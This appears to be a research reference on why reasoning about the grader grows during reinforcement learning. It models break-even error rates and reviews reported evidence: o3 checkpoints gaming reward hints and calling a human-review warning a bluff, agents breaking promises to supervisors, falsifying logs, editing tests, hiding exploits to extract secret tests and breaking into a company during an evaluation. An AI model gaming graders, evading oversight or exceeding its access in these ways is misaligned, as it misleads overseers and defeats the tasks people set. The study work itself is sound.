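With equal weights, the threshold that Li and colleagues derived matches the earlier rule that an exploit tried on every task has to succeed more often than honest work passes. A habit of considering the grader loses much less on a sound task than always trying the exploit, because the model can look for a gap, find none and then do the work.

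| | Gain on a flawed task | Loss on a sound task | Break-even share of flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit tried everywhere, honest pass rate 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| One exploit tried everywhere, honest pass rate 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Considering the grader, middle case | 0.475 | 0.015 | 3.1% |

This suggests how both theoretical models could be right. Suppose 5% of a large set of coding tasks have gaps in their tests, each needing a different exploit. Plain subtraction works only on the clock-change task, and training on the other tasks makes it less likely, as in the multiplication experiment. But the habit of asking what the tests leave out earns reward on many of the flawed tasks and loses little on the others. Training could therefore suppress each exploit as a fixed response and still strengthen the reasoning that finds exploits.

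Nobody has tested this inference in a language model. The outputs in *Wrong the Same Way* were two digits long, so the model had no room to reason. Li and colleagues note that a shared error in their setup is one identical string rather than a shared way of going wrong. *Physics of RL* involves no trained network. Geodesic assigns a pattern of thought its own average reward, calculated from the actions it leads to, but leaves training on several tasks as an open problem.

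The argument also depends on the habit losing little on sound tasks. A model that becomes convinced there is a gap whenever it thinks about the tests is closer to the first row of the table than to the last. For the clumsy reasoner described earlier, which is wrong about a sound test suite 20% of the time, the break-even share was 21%.

GRPO may further weaken the pressure against reasoning about the grader. If all outputs on a sound task pass and there is no length penalty, GRPO does not penalize the wasted reasoning. Only sound tasks on which some attempts fail can then discourage the habit.

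### Can a model keep the habit to suspicious tasks?

So far, the comparison assumes that the model reasons about the grader equally often on every task. If it could do this only on tasks where the grader is flawed, it would avoid the losses on other tasks, and even very rare errors could sustain the habit where they occur. The model would then keep reasoning about the task itself wherever the grader is sound.

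How far the habit spreads depends on transfer. Suppose an update on one kind of task changes the log-odds of considering the grader on the other kind by a fraction $\tau$ as much. If $e$ is the share of flawed tasks, and the habit starts out equally common on both kinds, the middle case's gain and loss give these initial rates of change, up to a common factor:

$$\text{flawed tasks: } 0.475\,e - 0.015\,\tau(1-e)$$

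$$\text{sound tasks: } 0.475\,\tau e - 0.015\,(1-e)$$

With no transfer, the habit grows on flawed tasks and shrinks on sound ones at any error rate. With full transfer, it grows or shrinks on both together, and the 3.1% threshold applies. The next table covers partial transfer. These equations, like the cost extension, are original to this reference.

| Share of flawed tasks | Low transfer | High transfer | Transfer at which the outcome changes |
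|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Grows on flawed tasks only | Shrinks on both | 32% |
| 2% | Grows on flawed tasks only | Shrinks on both | 65% |
| 4% | Grows on flawed tasks only | Grows on both | 76% |
| 10% | Grows on flawed tasks only | Grows on both | 28% |
| 30% | Grows on flawed tasks only | Grows on both | 7% |

So strong transfer can protect a model or harm it. Below the break-even rate, training on the sound tasks removes the habit even where it is rewarded, much as training on the other prompts removed the specific errors in the multiplication experiment. Above that rate, the habit spreads to tasks where it only loses reward, so errors on 10% of tasks could shape reasoning on all of them.

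The break-even rate also depends on how the habit is initially distributed across tasks. If it is ten times as common on flawed tasks as on sound ones, flawed tasks contribute ten times as much per task to the updates, and the break-even rate under full transfer falls from 3.1% to about 0.3%. The impossible-looking tasks mentioned earlier could have this effect.

#### The cost of telling the tasks apart

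To reason about the grader only on tasks where it is flawed, a model needs some sign of the flaw. An obvious sign, such as a visible test file with only two tests, takes almost no reasoning to notice, but the model can then use a fixed trick instead of reasoning about the grader. When the sign is less obvious, the model has to think briefly about the grader on every task to decide whether to think about it further.

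Suppose a brief check lowers the average reward by 0.0005 and flags 80% of flawed tasks and 10% of sound ones. The model continues to reason about the grader only on flagged tasks. If mistaken exploits on sound tasks also fall to a tenth of their previous rate, the loss per sound task drops from 0.015 to 0.002, and the break-even rate falls to about 0.5%.

That is probably too optimistic, because a model would mistakenly try to exploit the sound graders that look flawed. If all the mistaken exploits of the middle case happen on the suspicious-looking tasks, the loss per sound task is 0.011, and the break-even rate is 2.8%, hardly lower than before. Screening tasks saves tokens but may not prevent mistaken exploits, which lose more. Either way, the model still thinks about the grader on every task, though that thought may be as short as a sentence.

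#### Evidence on transfer

Experiments with trained models suggest that transfer varies widely, though most of these experiments measured exploits rather than reasoning. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in environments with exploitable flaws learned strategies that carried over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". EleutherAI's comparison of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models also suggests that $\tau$ varies between models.

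Visible signs of reward can help a behavior spread to new kinds of tasks. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models in a synthetic environment that displayed a payoff, such as an account balance. The models then pursued the displayed payoff in kinds of tasks they had not been trained on, even at the expense of the actual task. When the researchers changed what the display rewarded, the models changed their behavior to match. Models that had never seen the display during training stayed honest.

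The behavior thus depended on a cue, the display, and could appear in any type of task that included one. Even a model trained only on harmless money tasks would abandon a safe action it otherwise always took if a dashboard rewarded an unsafe one. Most graders are less visible than a dashboard, however, and a model that has to infer what a grader checks may not respond as consistently.

Reasoning about reward may also occur whether or not a task is suspicious. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, before its alignment training, responded to nearly any interaction with very long reasoning about what the environment was really about. The reasoning was especially extensive when a topic touched on reward, but it was similar in style and length in ordinary chat. This could be strong transfer, or the model could find almost everything suspicious. We can't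 place it in the table above without knowing how many of its training tasks had exploitable errors.

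## What has been observed in trained models, and does it reveal a threshold?

Researchers have seen reasoning about graders grow during the training of several large models. The most detailed evidence comes from one run at OpenAI, part of the training of its reasoning model o3. The run aimed only at capabilities such as coding, and safety training came later. Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, compared early and late checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Their published accounts don't give the graders' error rate in the run.

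### Reasoning about reward grew while successful hacking stayed rare

OpenAI used a monitor to flag metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight, and found that it became more common on both alignment tests and difficult internal engineering tests. A narrower kind of reasoning, recognizing that the task is an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of outputs on the alignment tests but stayed at zero on the engineering tests. So metagaming didn't grow only because the model learned to spot alignment tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the same results, quotes the model's guess that "the scoring may reward decision to decline due to missing clearance".

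The growth in metagaming didn't depend on longer reasoning. In a test called Log Falsification, where an agent comes under pressure to falsify records, the share of outputs with metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same. In such a case, a length penalty would not increase with metagaming, which could reduce reward only by displacing other work.

Reasoning about the evaluation depended on the incentives in the task. In one test, it increased over the run when the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but it did not increase significantly when they said that scoring below the threshold would. The model seems to apply this habit selectively rather than everywhere, and a selective habit can survive at lower error rates.

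The closest thing to an error rate is OpenAI's statement that observed successful reward hacking stayed very low across all training environments. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all episodes contained reasoning about the grader, and successful hacks occurred in 0.1% of episodes, all of which contained such reasoning. An episode with the reasoning would then have a 0.2% chance of a successful hack. If each hack gained 0.8, as in the middle case, the average gain per such episode would be 0.0016, about a tenth of the 0.015 lost on a sound task in that case.

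Given these numbers, grader errors could explain the growth only if the reasoning lost very little reward elsewhere, or if many successful hacks went unnoticed. Both are possible, and a subtly wrong patch like those Rajan found among accepted solutions would be easy to overlook. But we would also expect a low rate of observed hacking if the reasoning spread for some reason other than grader errors.

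### What does the model do with a visible reward hint?

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test of the same run. A user asks for, say, an odd number, while a field in the prompt suggests that an even number would earn more reward. The *gaming rate* is how often the model follows the hint instead of the user. It varied a lot with the wording of the instructions, but was consistently higher for the late checkpoint than for the early checkpoint or the finished o3.

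The model followed the hint more often as training went on when the hint's field was named "score" or "grade", but didn't follow it when the name had a negative meaning, such as "cost" or "loss". It therefore seems to have responded to what the field meant, not just to its presence. This is some evidence against the objection that the hint is so conspicuous that any model would assume it should use it.

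The late checkpoint also followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable, which the model decoded through reasoning alone. This suggests that the run had not taught the model to avoid long searches for a scoring rule, though one short puzzle is weak evidence about the token cost $c$ in ordinary training.

Threats had a limited effect. In one version, the prompt gave the percentage of responses that someone would check for compliance with the user's instructions. The late checkpoint reacted somewhat to the percentage but still followed the hint in some outputs when detection was almost certain. In another version, the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation. The gaming rate didn't fall to zero, and the model sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff because nobody could review so much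 data. The model also sometimes used the hint when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned.

In the break-even formula, a penalty for failed exploits makes grader-directed reasoning less attractive. The model's weak response to threats doesn't show that this reasoning is profitable despite penalties, because nobody carried out the threats and the researchers weren't training the model on this task. Its behavior reflects what it had learned in an earlier run that applied little pressure to seem well behaved.

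#### Safety training changed some tests much more than others

The finished o3's lower gaming rate is probably due in part to safety training between the late checkpoint and release. OpenAI's metagaming figures show that this later training had uneven effects.

| Test | Outputs with metagaming, late checkpoint | Finished o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
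| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

On Log Falsification, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight on this test or just stopped writing about it.

The late checkpoint also reasoned explicitly about reward on tasks from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an earlier paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, these tasks would have been part of alignment training if OpenAI had applied that paper's method to the model. That training would have started with a model that already reasoned about its grader, so it would have lacked the slow start that protects a run when such reasoning is rare.

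The toy environment is limited as evidence about thresholds because the hint is in every prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for an error or determine whether one exists. The test shows what a trained model does once it has learned how to score, but not how often errors had to occur for it to learn this.

### How does the grader gap measure sensitivity to reward?

A hint in a prompt can also make a model suspect a test. In one set of trials, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 favored the grader's stated preference over those of two other authorities by 19 and 40 percentage points. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden test, the differences became −9 and −5 points. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information about graders into the model's training instead.

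Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents describe only what graders and users prefer, never how a model behaves, so the model has no behavior to imitate.

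The opposing authority is there because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever graders reward. It could then switch to list comprehensions simply to please users. With the two preferences in conflict, the *grader gap* is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of outputs with a feature $f$, such as list comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is the opposite feature. $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing authority. The subscripts give the preferences in each copy's documents. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows the opposing authority has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

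A rate that starts near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore converted both rates to log-odds before subtracting. If $R_1$ is the first rate in the formula above and $R_2$ the second, the gap becomes

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

#### Results from four checkpoints

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies this method to four checkpoints of the o3 run. The researchers tested three neutral choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities in both directions, then measured each copy's coding style on 14 tests.

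Averaged over all the tests, the gap in favor of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints (estimated probability of a real increase 1.000 in each case). Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew too (probability 0.980).

The increase varied by task. It was very clear on short Python problems, but on a set of programming exercises the probability of an increase was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the pairing. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The average is therefore good evidence that the model became more sensitive to graders across this set of tests as a whole, but not on every kind of task.

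The largest published effect is on honesty. An agent has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish its task. The table shows the share of outputs in which the agent broke its promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Graders reward finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
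| Graders reward honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Grader gap | 16 points | 78 points |

At the early checkpoint, the first set of documents made the odds of a broken promise about twice as high as the second set did. At the late checkpoint, it made them about 68 times as high. The gap in log-odds therefore rose from about 0.75 to 4.2. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

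The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on documents saying that graders reward finishing the task therefore changed the rate little, while fine-tuning on documents saying that graders reward honesty changed it a lot. One explanation is that the model already assumed graders would reward a finished task. But both sets of documents drew attention to honesty, which probably also lowered the rate of broken promises.

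#### Could the gap have grown for another reason?

Later checkpoints also mentioned the synthetic documents more often in their reasoning. Among the longest fifth of outputs on ten of the tests, the share mentioning the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. In the four tests where the researchers broke these mentions down by authority, nearly all concerned the grader. A model could therefore show a larger gap because it recalls the documents more readily, without caring more about what graders want.

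To check this, the researchers kept only outputs that recalled the documents correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on each of those ten tests. Some of the growth may well reflect a greater readiness to think about graders. An account of thresholds must also explain that readiness, since a model can't reason about its grader without first thinking of it.

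The gap also differs from the frequency of grader-directed reasoning in the break-even formula. It measures how much behavior depends on beliefs about the grader, whether or not the model writes about them. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of outputs but acted to satisfy a grader in 39% to 42%. Because the gap comes from tests after training, it doesn't show whether the same sensitivity earned reward during training.

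### What do other models add?

The two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research are closer to a case with a known grader error. They learned to edit the test files while training on coding tasks with unit tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* compares them with the unmodified models on short Python problems.

| Model | Average grader gap, unmodified | After training as a reward hacker |
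|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

If the models could edit the test file on every task, close to 100% of episodes had an exploitable error. Growth in the gap at that error rate is compatible with any lower threshold. Both models learned to exploit the tests, but the gap grew by 53 points in one and 13 in the other, so the same kind of grader error can have very different effects on how sensitive a model becomes to graders.

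Anthropic has looked for signs of such reasoning inside its models during training, and the same paper describes some of the results. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented easier-to-hack environments differently from harder-to-hack ones, and this difference grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell.

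That drop in reward is the closest published evidence on $\Delta$, the average reward gained by thinking about the grader. It suggests that thinking about the grader raised reward in that training, but it doesn't show whether the extra reward came from exploiting the grader's errors or from correctly guessing unstated requirements. Interfering with a model's internal activity can also make it worse at the task itself, which would lower the reward.

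Released models still try to work out how evaluations score them. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked. Both findings come from evaluations after training, so they don't show how often the graders used to train these models made errors.

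### Can training on correct outputs teach a model to hack?

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tests whether a model can learn to hack without ever getting credit for a hack. The researchers used a prompt that encouraged a model to exploit its tests, then threw out every output that contained a hack. They trained the model on the remaining outputs, with the encouraging prompt removed. The trained model hacked more often than before, even though every final answer in the training data was honest.

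The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest answers. Under the encouraging prompt, the model thought about exploiting the tests even when it solved the problem properly. Training on those outputs reinforced the thoughts as well as the solutions. Later, without the prompt, the model had such thoughts more often and sometimes acted on them. The effect also depends on how much the model hacked before training, because the same procedure made models that already hacked a lot hack less.

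So training can strengthen reasoning about the grader even without errors in the final grade. But the experiment doesn't show that such reasoning would arise under a perfect grader in an ordinary run. The encouraging prompt made it unusually common, and the researchers selected outputs by their answers alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such reasoning would become more common only if the outputs containing it earned above-average reward.

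The result matters most once the reasoning has become common. If a developer discovers that a model has learned to think about its tests and then fixes every test, exploits stop earning rewards, but correct outputs that include such thoughts still get full marks. The thoughts could therefore persist long after the errors that first reinforced them are gone, unless they lower the pass rate or the developer penalizes length.

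### Why did the reasoning grow?

Four explanations fit at least some of the evidence from the o3 run. The most direct is that the graders had exploitable errors and the model found them through its reasoning. The very low rate of observed hacking makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic found that a model internally separates more hackable environments from less hackable ones, as we'd expect if grader errors influence attention to the grader, but that was a different model.

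The reasoning could instead have helped on honestly graded tasks, by leading the model to requirements that the task description left out. The growth on difficult engineering tests fits this explanation, because such tasks often leave details open. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that ambiguous situations prompt more thought about grading than routine coding does, though the researchers used this hypothesis to choose tests and did not measure it. If the reasoning does help on honestly graded tasks, its benefit $b$ might exceed all the losses, and the reasoning would then spread even at an error rate of zero.

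Reasoning about graders could have originated in pretraining text. Even the early checkpoint wrote about graders in about 30% of outputs on tests designed to elicit this. But that checkpoint had already gone through some reinforcement learning, which may have contributed to the rate. Pretraining alone also can't explain why the reasoning became more common during the run, so something in later training must have contributed to the increase.

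The last possibility is that reasoning about the grader spread as a by-product of something else training rewarded. A model that learns to check its work might start checking whether its program would pass as well as whether it is correct. On Log Falsification, the length of the model's reasoning stayed stable, so the growth there wasn't a by-product of longer outputs, but it could still have been a by-product of better checking. The experiment with perfect labels shows that reasoning about the grader can spread this way when it accompanies correct answers.

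An experiment could separate these explanations by starting from the same model and changing either the graders or the task descriptions. The table shows the results expected if only one explanation were true.

| Why the reasoning grew | Graders repaired, descriptions still vague | Graders repaired, descriptions complete |
|---|---|---|
| It exploited grader errors | Stops growing | Stops growing |
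| It found unstated requirements | Keeps growing | Stops growing |
| It came from pretraining text | Common from the start, little growth | Common from the start, little growth |
| It accompanied other useful reasoning | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Several explanations could be true at once, and the outcome would then depend on how much each contributed. Nobody has published this comparison for a large model.

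#### Does it matter what the model ultimately wants?

Part of the dispute about the o3 run is whether the late checkpoint pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argues that a scheming model would avoid an obvious reward hint because following it would reveal its misalignment. The reply is that the model often reasoned its way to the conclusion that nobody would catch it, or that the developers intended it to use the hint. Capability training had also given it little reason to avoid revealing misalignment.

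Even a very precise measurement of the grader gap can't show which of the two motives a model has, because a model with either one would change its behavior when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both. The motive matters for the threshold because a model that pursues reward for a distant goal may need extra reasoning, which would raise $c$.

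### Which measurements would reveal a threshold?

If grader errors drove the growth in reasoning about the grader during the o3 run, the run's error rate would be an upper limit on the threshold for that model under those conditions. To find a lower limit, researchers would need a comparable run with fewer errors in which this reasoning did not grow. The published accounts include neither the error rate nor such a run.

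An audit could estimate the error rate with moderate effort. If about 3% of episodes contain an exploitable error, checking a random sample of 1,100 would give the rate to within about one percentage point. The auditors would have to count every error the policy could reach and repeat the audit during training.

The reward difference is harder to measure. If 4% of episodes are flawed and half of all outputs pass, distinguishing the middle case's difference of 0.0046 from zero would take roughly 95,000 episodes with each kind of reasoning. The earlier example training run, with 4,096 outputs per step, produces about 4 million outputs in 1,000 steps, so a developer could have enough data if reasoning about the grader isn't too rare.

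A simple comparison of average rewards could still mislead, because models may think about the grader mainly when a task is hard, and hard tasks earn less reward whatever the model thinks about. Comparing outputs to the same prompt would remove much of this problem. Suppressing reasoning about the grader in some attempts, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, would be a more direct test, provided it left ordinary problem-solving intact. The results would have to be separated by whether the grading was flawed or sound, to show whether any gain came from exploits or from better guesses about the requirements.

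The most informative experiment would train copies of one model with grader error rates of, say, 0%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and track how often each copy reasons about its grader. Each error should need a different exploit, so that the model can't rely on one trick. Each rate would also need several runs, because Deng and colleagues found that chance can considerably shift when hacking starts. If reasoning about the grader became more frequent even in copies trained without grader errors, the threshold for those tasks would be below zero, and repairing the graders would not be enough to stop it.
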